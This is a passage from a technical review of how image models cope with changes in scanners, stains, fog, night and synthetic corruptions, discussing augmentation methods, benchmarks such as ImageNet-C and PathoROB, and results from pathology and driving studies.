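Slides scanned on several devices can also serve as training data. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted one model's features for the same tissue on different scanners. The cloud of points shifted between scanners but kept roughly the same shape. This distortion is fairly simple, which helps explain why brief retraining on paired scans can remove much of it.

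ScanGen, the method proposed in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, adds a small network between the foundation model and the classifier without changing the foundation model. Training makes features more similar when they come from one specimen scanned on different devices, and less similar when they come from different specimens scanned on the same device. This encourages the small network to discard scanner-specific information. The network is trained at the same time to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene from lung-cancer slides.

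The developers had 323 specimens, each scanned on six devices, and used 54 for the paired training. On 224 others, they measured how much the prediction for each specimen varied between scanners, as a fraction of the specimen's average prediction. ScanGen reduced this variation by 8% to 69% across five foundation models, and the AUC rose slightly for every model. Because the average prediction can be close to zero for borderline cases, a few uncertain specimens could strongly affect this measure.

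Training on more scanners improved agreement, up to about five scanners. Training on just three reduced the variation across all six test scanners by 27%. Adding similar scanners helped little, and the worst combinations most often included both Leica models. This suggests that, for a hospital that expects to buy an unfamiliar scanner, the variety of the training scanners matters more than their number.

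SPECTRA, described in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), changes the foundation model itself, so developers can reuse the result for other tasks. The training data are images of 46 tissue types, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven devices. The model receives a patch from one combination of stain and scanner and must pick out the matching patch from 900 candidates. All the candidates share a single combination, so recognising the scanner doesn't help. Training adjusts added components that have less than 5% as many parameters as the model.

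The developers kept two scanners and three stains out of training. The table gives PathoROB's index before and after fine-tuning. It also gives the share of patches that each model matched correctly, choosing from 256 candidates, between two sets of images that differed only in scanner or only in stain. Every set involved at least one scanner or stain left out of training.

| Model | PathoROB index | Matches across scanners | Matches across stains |
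|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 86% → 99.5% | 70% → 90% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 87% → 99.5% | 68% → 91% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 94% → 99.7% | 76% → 91% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 75% → 99.1% | 56% → 88% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 98% → 99.5% | 83% → 92% |
| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 76% → 99.7% | 60% → 93% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 85% → 99.1% | 70% → 90% |

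Before fine-tuning, Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 were at opposite ends of the PathoROB ranking but almost equal at matching patches across scanners. Thiringer and colleagues likewise found Virchow2 among the weaker models when only the scanner changed. A hospital replacing its scanner should therefore not choose a model by its PathoROB score alone.

The gains in the index somewhat overstate the improvement because the developers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The matching test used new combinations of scanner and stain but familiar tissue. Better evidence comes from a separate set of 38 slide-classification tasks, on which the average AUC rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038. On one dataset from The Cancer Genome Atlas, accuracy fell in nearly every test, by about 5 points on average. The models may have stopped relying on features that identify the hospital, or they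 may have lost useful biological information, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, also got worse for four of the seven models. This is a concern because unstable probabilities were the main problem in the Stockholm slides. The calibration test did not compare scanners, so SPECTRA may still make a patient's probability more consistent across scanners while making it less accurate overall. Testing this would require repeating the Stockholm experiment with the fine-tuned models.

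### Ordinary cameras

Outside medicine, researchers rarely have images of the same scene from several cameras. For example, the two driving datasets that Sakaridis and colleagues compared differ in their streets as well as their cameras.

ImageNet-ES, the dataset that Baek and colleagues made by photographing a screen, avoids this problem. Only the room light and the camera settings vary between photographs of the same image, so one of them must be responsible when a classifier recognises a dog in one photograph and misses it in another. They found that choosing better camera settings could improve accuracy significantly without a larger model. A robot or a phone can often take another picture with different settings, though a hospital can't keep rescanning every slide.

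They also found that existing OOD detectors, which are supposed to flag unfamiliar images, failed on these photographs. Researchers have mostly built and tested such detectors on images of unfamiliar objects, such as a zebra shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. An underexposed photograph of a dog still shows a familiar object, and whether a detector should flag it depends on whether the classifier can still recognise the dog. One classifier may recognise it when another fails, so no fixed list of bad camera settings would be right for both.

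## How does augmentation prepare a model for a predictable shift?

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, so a model's training loss rises whenever the alteration makes its answers worse. Augmentation works very well for differences in stain colour and for moderate simulated fog. It cannot recover an object that fog hides completely, and in a large 2026 comparison, detectors trained on simulated fog did no better in real fog than one trained only on clear images.

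### The augmented loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average error on the training images as small as possible. Let f_θ(x) be the model's output for image x, and let ℓ measure how far that output is from the correct label y. The ordinary training loss over n images is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

To augment the data, an engineer chooses a set of transformations, such as fog of various densities, and a rule for drawing one at random. The augmented loss averages over these draws as well as over the images:

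L_aug(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i E_t[ℓ(f_θ(t(x_i)), y_i)]

Here t is a transformation, E_t is the average over random draws of t, and the label y_i stays the same. The set of transformations usually includes one that leaves the image unchanged. The training program draws a new t each time it uses an image, so over many passes through the data it approximates this average.

Suppose two models classify a photograph of a car and a darkened copy of it. Model A gives "car" a probability of 0.95 on the original and 0.30 on the dark copy. Model B gives it 0.80 on both. If the loss is the squared error, (1 − p)², A's loss on the original is 0.0025 and B's is 0.04, so training on the original alone favours A. Adding the dark copy raises A's average loss to 0.246 while B's stays at 0.04, so training then favours B.

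For squared error, the augmented loss on one image splits exactly into two parts:

E_t[(f(t(x)) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var_t[f(t(x))]

The first part is the error of f̄(x), the model's average output over all the altered copies. The second is the variance of the output between copies, which is zero only if the model gives every copy the same answer. Any reliance on what t changes therefore adds to the loss. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss instead, which does not split as neatly but also penalises answers that vary between copies.

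Augmentation also weakens misleading clues. If most trucks in a training set were photographed at dusk, a model can lower its training loss by treating darkness as a sign of a truck. Randomly brightening and darkening every image makes that clue much less useful.

Some developers also penalise a model for responding differently to an image and an altered copy of it. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) penalises differences in how strongly each feature supports the correct label. On photographs from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, adding randomly altered copies to the training data raised F1, averaged over species, from 30.2% to 33.8%. The penalty raised it further, to 36.4%.

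The same paper proves when consistency is enough. It separates the content that determines an image's label from everything else, such as background and style. A model with the lowest possible loss on its training domain will also have the lowest possible loss in a new domain if its answers depend only on the content. The proof assumes that all content in the new domain also appears in the training domain, and that different content almost always produces different images. Dense fog violates the second assumption, because a road with a car on it and an empty road can produce the same grey picture.

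### Adding fog to a clear photograph

Fog blocks some of the light from an object and scatters daylight into the lens, which lays a pale veil over the scene. The standard equation for this is

I = J·T + A(1 − T), with T = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of a surface in the clear photograph and I is its brightness in fog, both on a scale from 0 to 1. T is the share of the surface's light that gets through the fog, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. T falls as the distance d or the fog density β increases. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) uses the meteorological definition of visibility, which is the distance at which T has fallen to 5%, or about 3/β. A β of 0.03 per metre means a visibility of about 100 metres.

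In this fog, T is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22, for a car 50 metres away. With A = 0.9, a dark car of brightness 0.2 becomes about 0.74, and the road behind it, of brightness 0.4, becomes about 0.79. The difference between them shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.045, because fog multiplies every contrast by T. At 10 metres, the same two surfaces become 0.38 and 0.53, and the car is still easy to see. A detector trained on such copies must find the distant car from much weaker edges. The engineer can keep the original boxes, since nothing in the scene has moved.

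A photograph does not record the distance d, so Mohamed and Huang first tried to fill in the gaps between laser distance measurements. This placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 metres away, so they switched to a neural network that estimates distance from a single photograph. They also had to choose the fog colour A. Copying it from a blue sky produced bluish fog, but real fog droplets scatter all colours about equally. They therefore used a neutral grey within the range of brightness they had measured in over 2,000 real foggy images.

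Varying the density of the fog in training images helps. Mohamed and Huang trained one detector on fog with a visibility of 150 metres and another on five visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. On simulated fog with the same mixture of five visibilities, the first had an mAP of 0.305 and the second 0.312, compared with 0.249 for a detector trained on clear images. Detectors trained on *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, also did better with several densities than with one. On that dataset, training on foggy images worked better than removing the fog with software before detection.

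### Varying the stain

For microscope slides, an engineer can vary the dyes instead of the weather. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues tested a three-step method in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019).

1. **Separate the stains.** Each dye absorbs a characteristic mixture of red, green and blue light. Taking the negative logarithm of a pixel's colour turns this absorption into a sum, so a short calculation can estimate how much haematoxylin (purple) and eosin (pink) the spot contains.
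2. **Jitter each one.** The program changes the two amounts independently, by a random ratio of up to 0.05 in a light version and 0.2 in a strong one.
3. **Recombine them.** It converts the new amounts back into an ordinary colour image.

Increasing the haematoxylin while keeping the eosin the same darkens the nuclei and leaves the pink background almost unchanged, as might happen if a laboratory left its slides in haematoxylin, the purple dye, for longer. Turning down the brightness would darken both the nuclei and the background.

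Tellez and colleagues trained networks on slides from one Dutch hospital for four tasks, such as finding tumour in lymph nodes. They tested the networks on nine sets of slides with different staining, eight of them from other institutions. When training added only rotated and mirrored copies, the average AUC over the nine sets was 0.67. Adding noise, blur and changes of shape, brightness and contrast raised it to 0.72, and adding light stain jitter as well raised it to 0.95. On lymph nodes from Utrecht, adding the stain jitter raised the AUC from 0.18 to 0.97. An AUC of 0.18 is far worse than guessing, so the network had probably learned a link between colour and tumour that was reversed in Utrecht.

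Strong random shifts of hue and saturation, which take no account of the dyes, also gave an average of 0.95, so the jitter did not need to imitate the chemistry. Removing colour and varying the brightness and contrast gave 0.94. Evidently the networks' main problem was that they relied on colour, and making colour unreliable or unavailable largely fixed it. Accuracy on the original hospital's slides fell only slightly, by less than 1% on average.

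This case is about as favourable to augmentation as possible, because the stains changed the colours but left the shapes of the cells visible, and the random colour changes covered those in the new slides. But a high AUC does not rule out shifts in the probabilities like those between the scanners in Stockholm.

### Turning day into night

Simulating night takes more than an equation for each pixel, because the light comes from different places than it does by day. *Sun Off, Lights On* (Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator that starts from a single daytime photograph. Neural networks estimate the distance, orientation and material of every visible surface and mark anything that might give off light at night, such as street lamps and headlights. The program removes the sun and switches on some of the lamps at random, using colours measured from real lamps. It then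 traces how their light would bounce around the scene and adds glare and camera noise. As with fog, the daytime labels still apply to the simulated image. *NPSim* (2025), a thesis on a similar method, gives this as a reason to simulate night.

Methods that only edit the 2D image often leave traffic lights and street lamps off, or leave traces of daylight in the sky. The new simulator avoids these errors, but it omits shiny reflections because its material estimates, which came from a network trained on indoor scenes, were too inaccurate. It also omits anything the daytime camera did not capture, such as a lamp around a corner.

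Tzevelekakis and colleagues tested the simulated images with a segmentation method that learns from labelled day images and unlabelled night images. On real night images from ACDC, the method's mIoU was 60.6% without the simulated images and 63.0% with them. This gain is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes entirely from trucks, whose score rose from 18.6% to 65.1%, while 12 of the 19 classes scored slightly lower. Trucks are rare in ACDC's night images, so the gain may depend on a handful of vehicles.

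A much cruder method, which gives a day image the broad colours and brightness of a night image, scored 63.4%. Tzevelekakis and colleagues suspect that their own images did no better because they were darker. The augmented loss keeps every label by design, even when the transformation has removed the evidence for it. A patch labelled "fence" in daylight may be solid black in the simulated night, but the model is still trained to label it "fence".

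### What heavy fog destroys

Fog is easier to simulate, so it offers a fairer test of whether augmentation can fully handle a shift that engineers predicted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added ten densities of fog to videos of drones filmed from the ground. It trained one detector on clear images and another on an equal mixture of clear and foggy images. The main score is a strict version of mAP, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The table shows six of the eleven conditions.

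| Fog density (β) | mAP, clear training | mAP, mixed training | Drones found, clear training | Drones found, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 75% | 86% |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 | 38% | 82% |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 | 19% | 76% |
| 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.314 | 4% | 65% |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 | 1% | 25% |

Mixed training raised mAP at every fog density, with the largest gain, 0.320, at a density of 0.09. But the mAP of the detector with mixed training still fell from 0.515 in clear air to 0.093 in the heaviest fog. Unrealistic simulation cannot explain this drop, because the same fog program produced the training and test images.

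The fog equation suggests a better explanation. The videos had no distance measurements, so the program used an invented distance, d = √1920 − 0.04ρ for a frame 1,920 pixels wide, where ρ is the number of pixels from the centre of the image. This makes the fog thickest in the centre, where most of the drones appear because the operators kept the camera pointed at them. Because the distance is invented, these values of β do not correspond to any real visibility.

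An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, so a drone that differs from the sky by half the full scale stands out by about 127 levels in clear air. If the drone is at the centre of the frame, the difference falls to about 14 levels at a β of 0.05 and to two or three at 0.09. The detector with mixed training still found 76% of drones at 0.09, so it had learned to use a very faint signal. At 0.14 the difference is about 0.3 of a level, which rounding will usually erase, and no training method can recover a drone from pixels identical to the sky around it. At 480 pixels from the centre, about four levels remain even in the heaviest fog, so most of the 25% of drones that the detector still found in that fog were probably away from the centre.

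The exact density at which the detector fails depends on how the fog is simulated. When Levy Birkental and colleagues spread the fog evenly over the frame, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.114 at the heaviest density instead of 0.022. Real fog would give a different curve, but at some density it would also remove all trace of a distant object from the image.

### Simulated fog and real fog

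Simulation is appealing because real examples are scarce. Foggy Driving, one of the real test sets listed in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, contains only 101 images. According to Mohamed and Huang, fog is hard to predict and expensive to film, and it tends to keep cars and pedestrians off the streets.

Researchers compared simulated fog with real fog. They trained detectors on 270,000 images from Waymo's driving dataset, either clear or with simulated fog, and tested them on 1,140 images of real fog from the Seeing Through Fog dataset.

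| Training images | Simulated fog (150 m visibility) | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Simulated fog, one density | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Simulated fog, five densities | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Training with simulated fog raised mAP by about a fifth on simulated fog. On real fog, both fog-trained detectors did slightly worse than the one trained on clear images. The result was much the same with fog from an older simulator. By contrast, a detector trained on roughly 800 of the real foggy images reached an mAP of 0.255 on unseen ones.

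The real images were also taken in different places from Waymo's, and a score of 0.065 is so low that fog is unlikely to be the only cause. If the detectors failed mainly because the streets or the camera were unfamiliar, even perfect simulated fog would have made little difference. Mohamed and Huang did not test the detectors on clear images from the same dataset as the real fog, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The 0.255 score is ambiguous for the same reason, since the detector trained on the real images learned their streets as well as their fog.

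Still, the fog equation leaves out much of what happens on a foggy day. *FogDrive* notes that real fog comes with changes in lighting, traffic and scene content. Real fog also softens shadows, but the simulated fog covers a sunny street with sharp shadows. Mohamed and Huang suggest removing these shadows in future work.

Making simulated fog look more realistic may not be enough to improve a detector. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images, one from their new simulator and one from the older one, and the participants judged the new simulator's image more realistic 93% of the time. They then trained detectors on fog from each simulator, estimating distances the same way for both, and finished the training on real fog. The detectors scored 0.272 with the new simulator and 0.279 with the old one, a difference well within the variation between training runs. People may notice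 a false tint that doesn't affect a detector.

Both scores were somewhat higher than the 0.255 from real images alone, so simulated fog may help prepare a model for training on real fog. With the much larger Waymo set, however, this preparation lowered the score to about 0.25 at the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A rate ten times higher produced a very small gain, to 0.257 with one density of fog and 0.261 with five. Mohamed and Huang compared the learning rates on the test images, so even this gain may be partly luck.

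WARLearn, a method that Levy Birkental and colleagues cite, had a more encouraging result. It trains a detector to produce similar features for clear images and copies of them with simulated fog. It scored 52.6% on a set of real foggy images, 2.1 points above the previous best method. The methods it was compared with were also designed for bad weather, so the gain does not show how much the simulated fog contributed.

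### The cost in clear weather

Training on fog also lowered the drone detector's mAP in clear air by about 9%, from 0.567 to 0.515. The Waymo detectors lost a larger share when they trained only on fog of a single density, falling from 0.335 to 0.293 on clear images. With five densities, including some light mist, they scored 0.308.

Part of the reason is visible in the augmented loss. If a share p of the training images is foggy, the loss is

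L_aug = (1 − p)·L_clear + p·L_fog

A larger p gives the clear images less influence on the parameters. A detector can use fine texture and distant detail in clear air, but these features are of little use in fog. A model of limited size may have to drop some of them to make room for coarser ones. Stain jitter presumably does so little harm because the shapes of cells are useful under every stain.

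Whether mixed training is worthwhile depends on how often fog occurs and how much a missed object matters. In the drone study, mixed training raises the score by 0.320 at a β of 0.09 and lowers it by 0.052 in clear air. It raises the average score only if at least 14% of the images are that foggy, since 0.14 × 0.320 is about 0.86 × 0.052. Few airports have that much fog, so a developer who chose a detector by its average score would usually choose the one trained on clear images, which would miss about four out of five drones in moderate fog. An airport that already measures visibility could avoid this trade-off by keeping both detectors and switching between them.

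## Does training on one kind of change protect against another?

Augmentation protects a model against changes that resemble those in its training images, but much less reliably against others. Networks trained on one type of pixel noise have scored close to chance on another. Mixing many alterations gives broader protection, but AugMix, a widely tested method that does this, lost about 40% of its benefit on corruptions chosen to look different from the usual ones.

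### Two kinds of noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photographs in 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. Each copy was trained on a different distortion, such as uniform noise, which changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Each network beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

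The networks did very badly when the type of noise changed. One trained on salt-and-pepper noise got about 6% correct on uniform noise, which is chance level with 16 categories. Other networks were trained on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two noises. They reached high accuracy on all eight but only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

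Geirhos and colleagues say salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise look much alike to people, but they base this on informal comparison, since they collected no human data for salt-and-pepper noise. A plausible explanation for the failure is that a network can learn to ignore the pure black and white pixels in salt-and-pepper noise and use the untouched ones, which doesn't work for uniform noise because it alters every pixel.

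### Leaving the test corruptions out of training

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

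To score a model on corruption c, they add up its error rates over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(model) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is a model's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over all 15 corruptions. A ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs, but its mean corruption error was 77%, so it lost about half of its advantage.

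Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because the score would then overestimate how well a model handles new ones. They allow training on other distortions and supply four extra corruptions for tuning.

*AugMix* (2019) describes an augmentation method that works within this rule. The method applies several chains of simple operations to a photograph, such as shifting it sideways or inverting its bright pixels, and blends the results. A single long chain can quickly ruin a picture, but blending several does less damage and keeps the variety. Variety matters because models tend to memorise a fixed set of alterations. The training loss also penalises the model for making different predictions on differently altered copies of the same photograph.

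A test may still be easy even if its exact corruption was left out of training. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on twelve corruptions and tested them on a thirteenth at the same severity. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy on six of the left-out corruptions.

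| Corruption left out | Ordinary training | Training on the other twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54% | 90% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 93% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 94% |
| Contrast | 82% | 90% |
| Fog | 90% | 91% |
| Brightness | 95% | 94% |

The gains were largest for noise and blur, where the training set still contained corruptions similar to the one left out. For example, a network tested on shot noise had trained on speckle noise. Accuracy on fog and brightness barely rose, but the ordinary network was already so accurate on them that there was little room for improvement.

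Accuracy was 90% on impulse noise but only 11% to 14% on salt-and-pepper noise in the earlier experiment, even though impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. The noise in the earlier experiment was much stronger. Ordinary networks scored near chance on it, compared with 54% on the impulse noise. Protection may therefore spread between types of noise when the noise is mild but not when it is severe.

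### Measuring how similar two changes look

Blending copies of a photograph that are shifted by different amounts produces an effect that closely resembles motion blur. Training on these blends can therefore prepare a model for motion blur even if the training doesn't explicitly include it. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) set out to measure how much this kind of resemblance matters.

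They started with a network trained on CIFAR-10 without any of the augmentations under study. Its last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, g(x). To place a transformation t in the same space, they applied it to 100 images and averaged the change in those numbers:

f(t) = average over x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

Two transformations are close if they move the network's features in a similar direction by a similar amount, even if they change individual pixels differently.

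An augmentation scheme produces many different transformations, so the team also needed a distance from a whole scheme to a corruption. They drew 100,000 sample transformations, A, from each scheme and took the distance from the nearest one to the corruption's average position. They call this the minimal sample distance:

d = min_{a in A} ‖f(a) − average over c of f(c)‖

Here c stands for random versions of one corruption, such as different patterns of fog.

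They measured the distance to the nearest sample because a model can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. The distance between the scheme's average and the corruption would not have reflected this, since it grew steadily as impulse noise became rarer.

They then built 2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes by including or excluding each of nine simple operations, five that change an image's geometry and four that change its colours. For each of the 15 corruptions, they ranked the schemes once by distance and once by the error of a model trained with each scheme. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur.

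A scheme with more operations could have both a smaller distance and a lower error simply because it is more varied, so the correlation alone does not prove that similarity matters. Two further results support the idea that it does. First, adding solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, moved a scheme much closer to impulse noise but hardly closer to motion blur, while adding sideways shifts did the reverse. Second, when the team trained models on fixed sets of AugMix's transformations, using about 100 of those nearest to the test corruptions slightly outperformed the full scheme, while using the most distant ones lowered accuracy by around 5 points.

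The distance predicted error poorly for some corruptions, with correlations of only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation. Mintun and colleagues suspect that the features they used represent brightness badly because it varies so much between photographs. The correlation for fog was 0.68 across the 512 schemes, but distance failed to predict the fog error of AutoAugment, a mixture of operations selected by a search program for accuracy on clean images. These results are a reason for caution in using the distance to judge whether a model is ready for changes in weather or daylight.

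### Corruptions chosen to look different

If augmentations help on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns, and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space they used. They set the severities so that an ordinary model made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection before looking at how any augmentation performed.

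Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and ANT trains a second network to generate noise that makes images hard to classify. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs with the textures of paintings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced DeepAugment, which passes a photograph through an image-to-image network while altering that network's internal calculations. The gains in the table are reductions in error compared with ordinary training.

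| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on the dissimilar set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
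| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions Patch Gaussian kept an eighth of its gain and AugMix kept about 60%. Broad schemes alter images in more ways, so at least one alteration is more likely to resemble a corruption that nobody planned for. The gains for ANT and the two DeepAugment rows are approximate because those models were trained with different settings from the ordinary model.

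The new corruptions do not seem to be harder in general. In five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation, the change in error ranged from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.1.

Even the broad schemes did well on only some of the new corruptions. No scheme reduced the error by more than 2.4 points on either of two corruptions that add sparkles to the image. Without two other corruptions, blue noise and a checkerboard, AutoAugment's average error would have been 57.3%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Its advantage depended almost entirely on which ten corruptions the team selected.

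Augmentation can also make an unfamiliar change more harmful. Mintun and colleagues built a similar test for CIFAR-10 that included chromatic aberration, a lens fault that leaves coloured fringes around objects. Patch Gaussian raised the error on these images from 43% to 60%, while AugMix lowered it to 19%. A developer who chose Patch Gaussian for its good score on the usual corruptions could have ended up with a model that made more errors on images from a cheap lens.

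Mintun and colleagues compare choosing augmentations to a small learning problem in which the training set is the augmentations, perhaps ten basic operations, and the test set is the 15 corruptions. They recommend holding back a separate group of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose.

### Fine detail and broad shading

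Training on noise makes models perform worse on some other corruptions, and similarity between corruptions does not explain why. Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as a pale sky above a dark road, and the high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur or gravel.

Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, while random noise contains all frequencies equally. Noise therefore obscures fine detail more than broad shading. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad shading. This helps with noise and some kinds of blur, but hurts when fog or a loss of contrast changes the shading.

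Their results mostly fit this account. In the CIFAR-10 tests, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92%, but lowered accuracy on fog from 90% to 72% and on contrast changes from 82% to 57%. On ImageNet, the same kind of training lowered accuracy on fog from 57% to 47%.

Filtering out fine detail before the image reaches the network had similar effects without noise in training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73% to 89% under Gaussian blur and fell from 90% to 82% under fog. This is good evidence that the loss of fine detail causes at least part of the trade-off.

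Yin and colleagues tried to use this account to prepare a network for fog by training it on random noise with the same average strength as their simulated fog at every frequency. Training on this "fog noise" reduced the network's accuracy from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the heaviest. Evidently, two changes can have the same mix of frequencies and still affect a network very differently.

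They suggest that a model can ignore fine detail more easily than broad shading because photographs contain much more broad shading. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes at low frequencies destroy the normal statistics of a photograph. An engineer therefore has less general protection against weather than against sensor noise.

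AutoAugment did much better. Even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, it raised accuracy on fog from 90% to 95% and on contrast from 82% to 95%. It improved results on every corruption except pixelation. The researchers concluded that varied augmentation can avoid many of the trade-offs, but doubted that augmentation alone would solve the problem.

Noise remains difficult for at least some models trained on far more images. *SwordBench* (2026) tests CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, on ImageNet-C's corruptions. Accuracy fell visibly starting at the third severity level under Gaussian noise and the fourth under shot noise. Only these two corruptions lowered accuracy consistently across different versions of the network. The benchmark does not test whether training CLIP on one of these types of noise would protect it against the other.

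### Simulated corruptions and real photographs

All these corruptions are computer-generated, and researchers have disagreed about whether resistance to them carries over to real changes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models. One of their main tests was ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set with new photographs.

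More accurate models usually do better on any test, so Taori and colleagues subtracted the expected part of the improvement. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the original ones. Effective robustness is whatever the model achieves beyond that prediction:

ρ = acc_new − β(acc_original)

Suppose models with 76% accuracy on the original photographs typically get 64% on the new ones. If one such model gets 66% instead, its effective robustness is 2 points.

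The correlation between effective robustness to simulated corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Several models resisted corruptions very well but gained little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted ImageNetV2 results better than the average over all corruptions did. But training on brightness changes or blur did not produce much effective robustness, so the link may not be causal.

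*The Many Faces of Robustness* supports the opposite view with 1,000 real blurry photographs, found by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects with the word "blurry". According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error.

The two results are compatible. ImageNet-C includes simulated blur, so methods that help with it have a good chance of helping with real blur. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs without added blur or noise, so it has much less in common with these augmentations. Mintun and colleagues propose this explanation themselves. They expect robustness to carry over where the simulated and real changes look alike, and probably not otherwise, but they did not test this on real photographs.

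Other results from both sides fit the proposal. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. These renditions differ from photographs largely in texture and colour, which the two methods alter. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* also reports that varied augmentation helped on ImageNet-R, but not on two other sets of real images, one of clothing and one of shop fronts.

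However, two changes with the same name are not necessarily similar, which may partly explain why Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog did not help their detectors in real fog.

### Weather, texture, shape and pose

Real photographs usually differ from training images in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what an augmentation has helped with. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these differences. They searched the internet for pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars and motorbikes, and kept 2,632 that differed from the training images mainly in one respect: the weather, or the object's texture, surroundings, shape or pose (the angle from which the camera sees it). The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier.

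| Difference from the training images | Ordinary training | With AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Weather | 69.2% | 75.2% |
| Texture | 76.2% | 82.1% |
| Surroundings | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| Shape | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Pose | 73.8% | 73.3% |

AugMix raised accuracy in unfamiliar weather by 6 points, although it does not simulate any weather. The classifier was still 12 points less accurate in that weather than on familiar images. Some of the gain reflects general improvement in the classifier, since accuracy on familiar images rose by 2.4 points.

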